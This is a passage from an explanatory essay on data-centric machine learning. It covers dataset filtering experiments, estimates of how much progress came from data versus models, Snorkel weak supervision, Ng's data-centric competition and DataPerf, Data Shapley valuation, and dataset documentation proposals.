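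These gains support the shortfall claim, at least for public research before 2024. The winning fastText filter was a simple word-counting program, built on software that had existed since 2016. If such a program can cut the cost of training by half or more, people had probably been doing too little of this kind of work. Two facts weaken the argument. Penedo and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft had already used educational filters on their private data, so the gap may have been mostly in published research. Nobody could have built FineWeb-Edu much earlier, because it needed a language model good enough to grade the pages.

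The computing time required also helps explain why an individual team might not do this kind of filtering. Grading all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of processor time, almost as much as training a model at DataComp-LM's largest scale, so a team training only one such model would have nearly doubled its computing. The work was worthwhile because everyone else could download the result.

### Rerunning changes to the model

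Evidence suggests that many published model improvements are smaller than they first appeared. Narang and colleagues (2021) tested many proposed changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in a single shared codebase. Most of the changes didn't meaningfully improve performance. The researchers suspected that many of the reported gains had depended on implementation details.

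Gundlach and colleagues tested some of the changes that the field had adopted, including different optimisers, ways of encoding word order and ways of keeping the model's internal numbers in range. They removed these changes from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the changes, taken individually, reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. The team also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture that it displaced and that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Because improvements overlap, combining the gains claimed in separate papers exaggerates progress.

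The benefit of one data improvement can also depend on which others have already been made. Li and colleagues found that mixing in Wikipedia, books and similar sources raised the score of a model trained on the web dataset C4 by 2.2 points. The same mixture lowered the score by 1.2 points when they had already applied their best filter to the web text.

Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer helped far more than the other changes to the model. The Transformer's advantage was a factor of 7.9 for an easy target and 29 for a harder one, so it seems to grow with computation. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated that early Transformers had an advantage of 352 times over LSTMs. That is a very long extrapolation, since the 2023 budget was more than 100,000 times the most computation they used on any LSTM, and their largest LSTM had only 20.5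 million parameters.

Equal tuning is also hard to achieve. The researchers who compared LSTMs with Transformers tuned the learning rate, which sets how large a step the optimiser takes, equally for both, but they acknowledged that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. People have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and very little time learning how to scale up LSTMs. Similarly, researchers long thought that SGD, an older optimiser, was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study brought their performance very close by choosing the right settings.

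### How much progress came from each

Researchers have also worked backwards from released models. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that training computation for language models had grown about ten-million-fold in roughly a decade, while "algorithmic progress" had made each unit of computation about 22,000 times as effective. Because these effects multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms, and on that basis computation accounts for a little over 60% of the combined gain.

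The 22,000 figure includes gains from better data, because the method compares how much computation successive models needed to perform equally well and credits any saving to algorithms. The forum post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* discusses an essay by Beren Millidge and reports his complaint that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" for any progress that computation doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers the term "software progress", which explicitly includes data, and finds it plausible that most of that progress has come from data. Its evidence includes the shift from raw web pages to heavily processed and synthetic text, and the billions that companies spend on data.

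*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how hard it can be to account for gains in training efficiency. It estimates that efficiency improved four- to eightfold a year for Meta's first two families of Llama models, depending on the family and the measure, with wide margins of error. It excludes distilled models, which learn from another model's output, because producing that output takes extra computation. The exclusion is sensible, but distillation is also one of the most effective ways to improve training data. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation. Counting only DistilBERT's training would give an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold, but would leave out the computation used to train BERT.

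Two recent studies separate data from models more directly.

| Study | Period | Measure of success | Treatment of better data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Predicting unseen text | Rough estimate from other research, left out of the total |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten sets of test questions | Measured separately from model changes |

Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and everything else apart from data and one other item contributes a combined factor of less than 10. That remainder includes a factor of 3.7 from "Chinchilla" scaling, the discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Chinchilla scaling is hard to classify because it changes how much data a model gets but not what the data contains.

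They estimated that better datasets contributed a gain of no more than a factor of 3, and considered even that too uncertain to include. If the gain were exactly 3, data would account for about 12% of the total including it, on a logarithmic scale. But their measure isn't suited to comparing datasets, because which dataset scores best depends on the text the researchers hold back for testing. For example, a model trained on encyclopaedias predicts encyclopaedias well and chat forums badly.

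Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, came much closer to the fair test. For the years from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public dataset typical of each year, and trained combinations of them. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, which collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb. With a budget of $10^{19}$ operations, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better models a gain of 3.7. The share that came from data is

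$$\frac{\log 12.0}{\log 12.0 + \log 3.7} \approx 66\%$$

The gains from the recipe and the dataset were mostly independent. A statistical model that added the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a team could benefit from the newest data without the newest architecture.

The two studies conflict less than the headline figures suggest. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so Patel and Han's period begins after the change that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable. Both studies found that later refinements to the architecture saved fairly little computation. Some of the best public filters also date from 2024 and 2025, too late for the earlier period. Together, the results suggest that the Transformer was worth more than any dataset, and that data improvements were worth more than model improvements for several years afterward, at least in small models and on the kinds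 of questions these researchers asked.

Patel and Han argue that model research was still valuable, mainly because it made enormous training runs possible by preventing the calculations from becoming unstable or the hardware from running out of memory. A compute-equivalent gain measured at a small scale doesn't reflect this benefit, since small runs rarely hit those problems.

The relative contributions of data and algorithms may also be changing. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, conceded that real algorithmic advances were starting to contribute more than in 2022–2024, citing new architectures from DeepSeek and Google and a new optimiser called Muon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models, which OpenAI measured on its own code, had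 fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Better training text could produce such a drop, particularly if it included more code, but so could a better architecture or more computation, and the published curve doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### When filtering stops helping

The best filter depends on how much computation is available. In DataComp's smallest contest, the combined filter that later won left only 1.4 million pairs, apparently too few to learn from. Its average score was 14.4, compared with 17.3 for the caption-matching rule alone, which kept 3.8 million pairs.

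A strict filter can also leave too little text for very large training runs. Li and colleagues' final dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, so a run of 15 trillion, the length of Llama 3's, would go through it about four times. Patel and Han cite evidence that repeating a dataset dozens of times works worse than using a larger one of lower average quality. Large models may also have enough capacity to train on mediocre text without losing much performance, while small models need more selective data.

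DataComp-LM largely avoids this problem by design. At every scale, its pool has about 57 times as many tokens as the model will see, so an entrant can discard 90% and still have more than enough. A company training a leading model can't increase the supply of web text in proportion to its budget. The contest found that small experiments predict which dataset will do best at 6.9 billion parameters. This is encouraging for people who train models of that size, but it is weaker evidence about much larger ones.

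In DataComp's table, the gains seem to shrink with scale, falling from 10.0 points to 4.2 between the two largest scales. This is partly because there are fewer errors left to correct. The best filter removed 32% of ImageNet errors at the second-largest scale and 25% at the largest, a much gentler decline. Li and colleagues' final run used roughly 10,000 times as much computation as Patel and Han's largest, and the resulting model still compared well with those from big companies. The benefits of filtering can therefore persist through large increases in scale, though no public experiment has tested them at the budgets of the leading developers.

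A filter may also raise scores by choosing training data that resembles the test. DataComp's combined filter selects images similar to those in ImageNet, which is one of the tests. On tasks that match images with descriptions, a filter that did not use ImageNet did slightly better at the largest scale, scoring 62.0 against the combined filter's 60.8. The question-and-answer examples used to build the DataComp-LM filter likewise resemble an exam more than most web pages do.

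The gains don't seem to come from leaked answers. Gadre and colleagues removed near-copies of test images from the pool. When Li and colleagues deleted passages that matched questions from MMLU and another test and retrained their model, the scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU. But a filter can still favour data that resembles a test in style and subject, even if the data contains none of the test's questions.

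FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours pages about education and history over those about business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better than ordinary FineWeb models at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, but worse at predicting Reddit, general web text and tweets in African American English. That is a reasonable trade-off for a model meant to answer science questions, but a poor one for a model meant to understand what people write to each other. A higher MMLU score wouldn't reveal that the model had become worse at predicting these other kinds of text.

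One response is to choose the data mixture by experiment instead of discarding everything below a quality cut-off. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open Marin project combined 152 public datasets. The team removed duplicates and text that overlapped with benchmarks, then sorted the rest into 200 groups, covering 40 topics at five quality levels. It trained about 1,000 small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would score best. Some low-quality text stayed in because models encounter messy text in use. The method still optimizes for benchmark scores, so it can neglect abilities that the benchmarks don't measure. It also assumes that the best mixture for a small model suits a large one.

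### The case for data frugality

Selection can also reduce the energy used in training, even when it doesn't improve the model. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, call this data frugality, which means removing redundant or uninformative examples to get the most learning out of each one that remains. They cite two selection methods that discarded 25% and up to 35% of ImageNet's training images without lowering accuracy. They also measured energy use on three architectures and found that training on 25% fewer images used 24% to 33% less energy.

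The measurements used a random quarter of the images, which takes almost no computation to choose. A careful selection can take as much computation as a full training run, because some methods have to train a model on all the images to identify which ones matter. At those rates of saving, the computation saved makes up for the selection after three or four further runs, so a team that trains only once is better off keeping all the images.

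The calculation is very different for the field as a whole. Wilson and colleagues estimate that researchers trained models from scratch on ImageNet about 46,000 times between 2017 and 2025. If everyone had used a shared version with a quarter fewer images, they would have saved 1.4 to 1.9 gigawatt-hours. That is a modest amount, less than a 100-megawatt data centre uses in a day. But selecting the images would have taken only the equivalent of one training run, so the energy saved would have far exceeded the energy used. This is a clear example of too little data work being done because most of the benefits go to other people.

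There are good reasons not to prune every dataset. A subset that preserves average accuracy may lose rare cases, which are important in self-driving. Images that are redundant for a classifier may be useful for training an image generator. Wilson and colleagues tested only images, so their figures may not apply to language models. If training takes less computation, people may run more experiments and use as much energy as before. Researchers who train on the smaller ImageNet also can't compare their results directly with those from the full dataset.

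Advocates of frugality haven't always measured the savings either. Wilson and colleagues reviewed ten papers on data selection methods. Eight gave computational efficiency as a motive and three gave energy efficiency, but only one measured the energy saved.

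## What data-centric researchers propose

People who think machine learning neglects data disagree about the remedy. Some want to make data improvement an engineering discipline, with its own tools, contests and scores. Others ask for care and accountability, meaning written records of how a dataset was made and named people who are responsible for it. Others want to raise the status of data work, so that researchers choose it as readily as work on models.

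### Models as a commodity

The engineering programme began before other people named it "data-centric AI". Members of Hazy Research, a Stanford group, say in an undated post on the Stanford AI Lab blog that they began giving talks at universities and companies in about 2016, arguing that models were becoming a commodity and that training data would drive further progress. They called their approach "data programming" and later "Software 2.0", a phrase they took from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

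The group and friends at Apple had noticed that teams often wrote new models when they would have done better to study their problem and its data. The post also gives a rough estimate that, on benchmarks after 2017, new ways of altering, labelling and feeding in data added about ten points of accuracy, while new models added a few tenths of a point. The post describes itself as biased, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with the Transformer, which appeared in 2017 and saved far more computation than any other change to the model that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

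### Rules in place of labels

Labelling by hand is slow and has to start again whenever a team redefines its categories. The group's main technical contribution was weak supervision, which replaces hand labels with labels from several easily obtained but unreliable sources and estimates how reliable each one is. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for doing this.

An expert starts by writing labelling functions, short programs that each apply one rule of thumb. In one example from the paper, the task is to find sentences in medical articles that report a chemical causing a disease. One labelling function checks for the word "causes" between the two names. It returns "true" if the chemical comes first, "false" if the disease comes first, and no label if the word isn't there. Another function might look the pair up in a database of known effects.

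Snorkel then estimates each function's accuracy without seeing any correct answers, using only how often the functions agree. A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose three functions vote yes or no on every sentence, are each right more often than not, and make their mistakes independently. If functions $i$ and $j$ are right with probabilities $a_i$ and $a_j$, the share of sentences on which they agree, $g_{ij}$, satisfies

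$$2g_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Three functions make three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. For the first function, the solution is

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}$$

If functions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of sentences, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.64, so function 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for function 2 and 70% for function 3.

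Now suppose function 1 votes yes on a sentence and the other two vote no. If yes and no are equally common overall, the probability that the answer is yes is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 0.49$$

A majority vote would record a plain "no", whereas Snorkel would keep the 49% probability. A model trained on the labels would then learn almost nothing from this sentence, which is right because the votes give almost no evidence either way. In the last step, an ordinary model trains on these probabilities and can learn to recognise cases that none of the rules cover.

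The method's weak point is its assumption that labelling functions make independent mistakes. Two functions that rely on the same faulty database will agree and look accurate even where both are wrong. Snorkel is designed to detect and correct for such overlaps. Ratner and colleagues found that modelling the functions' accuracies and overlaps improved the final model's performance by 5.81% compared with counting every vote equally.

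In a user study of Snorkel, experts built models 2.8 times as fast, and the models performed 45.5% better on average than models from seven hours of hand labelling. Across two collaborations with US government agencies and four public datasets, models trained with Snorkel came within an average of 3.60% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled collections. Hand labels still gave slightly better results, so Snorkel mostly saves time and money. Users still need some hand-labelled examples, a few to develop their labelling functions and a separate set to test the result.

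### Ng's campaign and competition

Andrew Ng brought the idea to a much larger audience in 2021. In *Data-Centric AI Development*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, he described an AI system as code plus data and proposed a benchmark that would hold the code fixed and let people improve the data. He expected the subject to need as much research as deep learning had. Among other things, he wrote, developers needed better ways to find inconsistent labels, notice when conditions no longer matched the training data, merge sources that disagree, record where data came from, and decide what to collect next "rather than collecting more of everything".

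The Roman-numeral contest that led to DataPerf opened that June, and *Ready, Set, Improve the Data!* (2021) set a deadline of 4 September. The organisers supplied a noisy set of images of the numerals from one to ten and a fixed model, a shortened version of the image-recognition network ResNet50. Entrants could delete, relabel, alter or add images, up to a total of 10,000, and choose which to use for training and which for validation. The organisers then trained the model on each submission and scored it on images that the entrants couldn't see. Separate prizes went to the highest scores and the most innovative methods.

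The organisers' summary in *How We Won the First Data-centric AI Competition* puts the starting set at 1,500 images. Mukherjee, an entrant, reports in *preparing a Roman MNIST* that he still had about 2,500 after throwing out the unusable ones, so the version he received must have been larger. He moved misfiled images to the right folders, asked friends and relatives for handwriting samples, and assembled numerals from public collections of handwritten letters. He also mirrored images of IV to make VI, and spent over half an hour making a hundred images of VII and VIII by drawing or erasing a stroke. He won nothing, and the handwriting he had gathered did not resemble the test images.

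That is a realistic lesson, since a team that doesn't know what inputs its system will receive in use can't tell which extra data will help. It also shows a limit of the contest, because a team working in a factory or clinic could have gone to see what those inputs were.

According to *Congrats to the Data-Centric Competition Winners!*, 489 individuals and teams submitted 2,458 datasets. The three best scored between 86.0% and 86.4%, slightly above the 85.8% that the later DataPerf paper gives as the contest's result. Mazumder and colleagues report that successful entrants worked in a similar cycle. They picked seed images, made altered copies, trained a model, grouped its mistakes, and went back to the seed images that resembled those mistakes.

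Ng's argument for data-centric AI was partly economic. MIT Sloan's *Why it's time for 'data-centric artificial intelligence'* reports him saying that tens of thousands of possible AI projects, worth $1 million to $5 million each, were sitting idle in fields such as manufacturing and health care. Every factory makes something different and may need its own model, but nobody can hire 10,000 machine-learning engineers to build 10,000 models. If the model is standard, people who know the product can improve the system by improving its training examples.

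Ng also had a commercial interest. Fortune (2021) reported that his company, Landing AI, had just raised $57 million, and the company was building a platform for this kind of work. He mentioned the platform in another letter to his readers, *Toward Systematic Data Engineering*.

In the same letter, Ng concedes much of a common criticism, that the label renames older research on data management. He wrote that experienced practitioners had been engineering data by hand for decades but lacked a shared vocabulary and tools. Snorkel's creators published in a database journal, and data cleaning was an established subject in that field long before 2021. The criticism is mostly right about the techniques, but the fixed-model contest was less familiar. A database researcher can call a table clean when its entries are correct and consistent, whereas Ng's contest judged a dataset by what a model learned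 from it. By that standard, altered copies of good images helped more than corrected labels.

### DataPerf

Mazumder and colleagues turned the experiment into DataPerf, an ongoing set of contests. A working group at MLCommons, a non-profit with more than 50 members, runs the contests on an online platform, and each contest's leaderboard stays public after it ends. The first version had five tasks, several of which used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

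| Task | What entrants submit | What decides the score | Organisers' baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing speech | At most 25 or 60 clips for teaching a model five words, in each of three languages | F1 of the trained model | English, 25 clips: 0.32 or 0.49, depending on the method |
| Choosing images | Training images for "cupcake", "hawk" and "sushi" | F1 of the trained model | 0.78 to 0.81 |
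| Debugging | A method for ranking training images by the harm they do | Share of images a person must check before the model reaches 95% of its accuracy on clean data | 51.75% in random order, 15.54% with the best method |
| Buying data | A plan for spending a fixed budget among several sellers | Performance of the trained model | 0.73 to 0.77 buying evenly, 0.68 to 0.73 from one random seller |
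| Testing image generators | Requests that expose gaps in a generator's safety filters | Number and variety of confirmed failures | None |

The speech task draws on a collection of more than 340,000 words in 50 languages, which software had cut from longer recordings. Some clips lose the end of a word, and others include part of the next one. The stronger English baseline used confident learning to reject suspicious clips. In the buying task, entrants see only five samples from each seller, some summary statistics and the price list, because real sellers are reluctant to show a whole dataset before payment. Spreading the money evenly beat buying from a single seller in all five simulated markets.

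In the debugging task, a person checked fewer than a third as many images as they would have in random order. But the organisers had planted the errors themselves, by reversing some labels at random and replacing others with a machine's guesses, and errors that people make may be harder to find. The task on image generators differs from the rest because it produces evaluation data. Data work and model evaluation are commonly confused in this way. When Zha and colleagues searched for benchmarks of data work, many of those they found evaluated models instead.

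DataPerf keeps the model fixed in its training-data tasks, but critics of data-centric AI object that nobody can improve data and models separately. A dataset that suits a small classifier may be wrong for a large network, and in DataComp the best filter changed with the scale of training. The winning dataset in a DataPerf contest is therefore the best for that model, but perhaps not for any other. Such contests can still be useful, because Patel and Han found that gains from newer data and newer models mostly added up, at least in small language models. Mazumder and colleagues also planned a division in which entrants would submit an algorithm for the organisers to run on data the entrants had never seen, which would test whether a method works beyond the dataset it was developed on.

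### What one example is worth

The best debugging baseline, DataScope, estimates how much each training example contributes to the model. It does this by approximating the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value to training data in *What is your data worth?* (2019).

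The obvious way to value an example is to remove it, retrain, and see how far the score falls. This goes wrong when examples overlap. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, give a small case that makes the problem clear, which can be retold with hospitals. Three hospitals offer photographs for training, and the test covers three diseases equally. Hospitals 1 and 2 both have photographs of the same two diseases, and hospital 3 has photographs of the third. A model recognises a disease if it has trained on it, so its accuracy depends on which hospitals take part:

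| Hospitals | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing either hospital 1 or hospital 2 from the full set does not lower the accuracy, because their data cover the same diseases. This measure therefore gives each hospital a value of zero, even though removing both would cut the accuracy from 1 to 1/3.

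The Shapley value avoids this by considering every group that a hospital could join. With $n$ contributors, and $v(S)$ as the score of a model trained on group $S$, the value of contributor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The sum runs over all the groups that don't include $i$, and the binomial coefficient in the denominator is the number of such groups of the same size, so each size counts equally. Hospital 1 adds 2/3 on its own. It adds nothing to hospital 2 and 2/3 to hospital 3, an average of 1/3, and it adds nothing when both of the others are there already. Its value is

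$$\phi_1 = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3} + 0\right) = \frac{1}{3}$$

Hospital 2 has the same value by symmetry. Hospital 3 adds 1/3 to the accuracy of every group it joins, so its value is also 1/3. The three values add up to the full accuracy of 1.

Ghorbani and Zou defend the formula by listing conditions for a fair valuation. An example that never changes the score should be worth nothing, two examples with identical effects should be worth the same, and if the score is a sum of parts, an example's value should be the sum of its values for each part. They show that only the Shapley value satisfies all three conditions, up to a constant scaling factor.

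Calculating this value exactly is infeasible for real datasets. With 1,000 patients there are about $10^{301}$ possible groups, and each one requires training a model. Ghorbani and Zou approximate it by adding patients one at a time in a random order, recording how much each improves the score, stopping when further additions barely change it, and averaging over many orders. In their experiments, mislabelled examples tended to get the lowest values, so a person checking the lowest-valued examples first found them early. The values also helped in choosing new data from a pool of 2,000 candidates, where adding the patients who most resembled valuable ones improved a disease-prediction model faster than adding patients at random.

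Shapley values can be a poor guide to choosing a training set. In the hospital example, all three hospitals have a value of 1/3, but hospitals 1 and 3 together reach full accuracy while hospitals 1 and 2 stay at 2/3. The values would also all be 1/3 if each hospital had photographs of a different disease, and then every pair would be equally good. Someone who sees only the values can't tell these situations apart. Wang and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, choosing between datasets by their Shapley values can be no better than guessing. They also prove that the method picks the best set when the data are a mixture of good and bad examples and replacing a bad one with a good one never makes the set worse. The method is therefore better suited to finding wrong labels than to choosing among sources that are all sound.

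Newer methods avoid retraining. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, estimate values while a model trains. At each step, training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. The method checks whether the adjustment due to one training example $z$ would also reduce the error on a validation example $z'$, and adds up the results:

$$\phi_z \approx \sum_t \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

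Here $w_t$ is the parameters at step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the size of the step, and $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest. The sum covers the steps that used $z$. The value is positive if the directions for $z$ and $z'$ are similar, because learning from $z$ then helps with $z'$, and negative if they are opposed.

Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, an early language model, and the Pile, a large text collection whose creators had already filtered it. About 16% of the data had negative value, and a model trained without it learned faster and performed better. General text was most useful early in training, and more specific text later. The 16% figure depends on the validation examples, so text that hurts performance on one set of examples could improve it on another.

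Later researchers have looked for estimates that require even less computation. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) reports that some approximate the Shapley value more efficiently, while others replace it with a measure that needs no training, such as a language model's rating of how useful an example is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* reports an average correlation of 0.66 between one such shortcut and the ranking from a more compute-intensive calculation. That correlation is high enough for deciding what a person should check first but too low for setting anyone's pay.

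Ghorbani and Zou hoped that fair valuation would lead to fair compensation for people's data. But the Shapley value measures how much data adds to a score, which can be very different from the labour or skill that went into producing the data. In the hospital example, if only hospitals 1 and 3 took part, hospital 1's value would be 2/3. When hospital 2 joins with similar photographs, hospital 1's value falls to 1/3, although its staff did the same work.

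Critics say the engineering programme as a whole ignores who makes the data. This is a fair criticism of DataPerf's selection tasks, in which entrants choose among existing images and clips. It is less fair to Ng, who urged companies to have subject experts do the labelling and to settle disagreements about labels with them. But his advice is mostly about what experts can do for the system, and it does not address what the system's owners owe the people who label for it.

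### Datasheets, data statements and archives

The accountability programme is concerned first with those people and with anyone a dataset describes. Its best-known proposal is the datasheet. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset come with a document like the one that accompanies an electronic component. The builders answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses they recommend or advise against, and who will maintain it. They also report who collected the data and how much those workers were paid. Gebru and colleagues advise against automating the answers because they want the builders to think about each one.

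The same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for collections of text and speech. A data statement gives the reasons for choosing the texts, the exact variety of language rather than just "English", and the backgrounds of the speakers and annotators. A system trained on American news may fail on Nigerian English, and a buyer can anticipate this only if someone has documented which variety the training data contains. A short version of 60 to 100 words is meant for papers that only use the dataset.

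Both proposals describe a dataset that somebody has already decided to build. In *Lessons from Archives* (2020), Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru asked machine-learning researchers to change how they make that decision. Archivists usually write a mission statement and a collection policy before they acquire anything, then use them to appraise what they are offered. Machine-learning researchers more often take what is available and look for problems afterwards. Jo and Gebru recommended written policies, codes of conduct, consortia in which institutions share the cost of collecting, and community archives in which people control the records about themselves. They also wanted data collection to become a specialty with full-time staff.

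Archival practice is expensive, and nobody can appraise trillions of words of web text one document at a time. It is better suited to smaller collections, particularly evaluation data, where a few thousand well-chosen items may determine which system people buy. Tattle, whose contributors choose topics and help define abuse, comes close to a community archive.

Some evidence suggests that datasheets help when people read them. Karen Boyd (2021) gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while they worked with it. The 11 who had a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. The experiment was small, and engineers who notice a problem may still use the dataset if it is convenient.

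Adoption of dataset documentation is uneven. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou (2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards, the description pages on the sharing site Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or popular datasets may have more people to document them. The section on social impact, bias and limitations was usually among the shortest. Builders tend to say little about the issues most important to the accountability programme, which is understandable if they fear that reviewers will hold disclosed flaws against them.

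### Records for a dataset's whole life

A datasheet written just before release can easily become a justification of choices that nobody thought about at the time. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore propose a separate document for each stage of a dataset's life, as software engineers do for software.

| Document | Questions it answers | People responsible or consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Does anyone need this data, and for what? | Requirements owner, people with a stake in the use |
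| Design document | Would an existing dataset do? What are the trade-offs? | Design owner, subject experts |
| Implementation diary | What did the team do, and why? What went wrong? | Implementation owner, data creators and labellers |
| Testing report | Does the dataset meet its requirements? Is it safe to use? | Data scientists, adversarial testers |
| Maintenance plan | How will the team find and fix errors and outdated material? | Maintainer, funder, people who report or contest errors |

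An adversarial tester looks for ways the dataset could cause harm. In C4, a collection of web pages, filtering with a list of rude words removed health information for gay and transgender readers. The scheme might have prevented this. The design document would have recorded the decision to use the list, and a tester examining the discarded pages could have found the problem before release.

The scheme is strictest about maintenance. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that a team should not create a dataset if it can neither maintain it nor accept the risks of leaving it unmaintained. Many academic datasets in use today, including unofficial copies of ImageNet, would fail this test. Applied literally, the rule would also prevent small teams from publishing much useful work, and it would be fair only if funders started paying for upkeep.

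Writing the documents also takes time from people who are already busy. Hutchinson and colleagues want employers to treat this work as a central part of somebody's job and to judge requirements by how well the dataset serves its users over many years. They acknowledge that information is only the first part of accountability, which also requires that somebody can question the builders and that there are consequences. A company that writes all five documents but lets no one reject a dataset gains little more than good records.

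### Data excellence and the argument about measurement

Researchers at Google and several universities have promoted a related agenda called data excellence. In *Data Excellence for AI*, Lease and Paritosh (2022) write that the rush to collect data has favoured low cost, size and speed over maintainability, reliability, validity and fidelity. They use "fidelity" to mean how well a dataset represents reality, and "validity" to mean how well it explains things related to what it records. A set of clearly lit photographs with agreed labels might be highly reliable but have low fidelity, because some real photographs are dim or ambiguous. Dataset builders often reduce fidelity further by dropping items on which annotators disagree.

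Lease and Paritosh point out that the usual scores, such as accuracy, measure how well a model fits a dataset. They found no standard measure of how well the dataset fits the world, and they see this as one reason good data work goes unrewarded. They call for testing data directly, as programmers test code for defects before releasing it. In a related contest, CATS4ML, participants searched a public image collection for pictures that models confidently get wrong. Mazumder and colleagues report that the contest produced 15,000 such pictures.

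This is a real disagreement with the engineering programme. DataPerf judges a training set only by the score of the model trained on it, while Lease and Paritosh warn against judging data quality by model performance. The engineers have the better case on training data, since sensible-looking choices about web text often failed to improve a model in the DataComp-LM and FineWeb experiments. But a model's score can't be used to judge evaluation data, because those data determine the score. Somebody has to compare the test with the conditions of use, as the rejected photographs in Thailand showed.

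### Raising the status of data work

Better tools and records may not be enough if researchers still see data work as a poor career move. A 2023 proposal blames a lack of institutional and cultural incentives for the slow response to repeated calls for better data. It suggests presenting data work as more technically rigorous so that it becomes part of already prestigious lines of research, such as model innovation.

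Researchers have presented data work as a mathematical or algorithmic problem before. Hazy Research had trouble interesting other researchers in messy data, but weak supervision gave them a statistical problem with theorems and an algorithm. The Shapley value similarly gave a mathematical form to the question of which examples to keep. Most of the computer-vision dataset papers that Scheuerman and colleagues read included a new algorithm, so many dataset builders may already use this strategy. A researcher can try it immediately, without waiting for reviewers to change their minds.

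The objection is that this leaves the old ranking in place, because data work would earn respect to the extent that it resembled model work. An elegant way to combine noisy labels would qualify, but spending two years persuading hospitals to share records or keeping an old dataset up to date would not. Annotators would gain least, because their contribution to a paper is the hardest to present as an invention. Researchers might also choose data problems for their mathematical interest and neglect dull ones that matter more.

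Hutchinson and colleagues would rather change what the field respects, by giving data a central place in the curriculum and recognising papers about data. They also argue that thorough documentation would make the labour visible. *Reimagining Data Work* applies the same idea to annotators. Its organisers describe annotation as intellectual, emotional and physical labour, and wanted to show the skill and time it takes.

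Ng expects data work to gain status because it is useful. After the 2021 competition, he recalled that ten years earlier most people had found neural networks uninteresting and preferred to design features by hand, and he predicted that data would soon attract as much interest as models. Neural networks did gain status once they started winning contests, but the existing rules of those contests already rewarded methods, and data work can't win until contests adopt different rules.

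The objection to borrowing prestige from other fields is strongest where the dull work matters most. But a researcher can present a labelling method as statistics to publish it this year and still argue that maintenance deserves credit. The danger is that researchers will stop once the method is published, since those best placed to demand further change would have just been rewarded.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with people's values and intentions. In a 2025 position paper, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Min-Hsuan Yeh and colleagues argue that the field has concentrated on algorithms and training objectives and underestimated the importance of data. Human feedback can be unreliable, what people want changes with time and context, and AI systems that supply feedback in place of people may fail to capture human values. They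 call for better ways of collecting feedback, more robust methods of cleaning it, and rigorous checks on whether it is correct.

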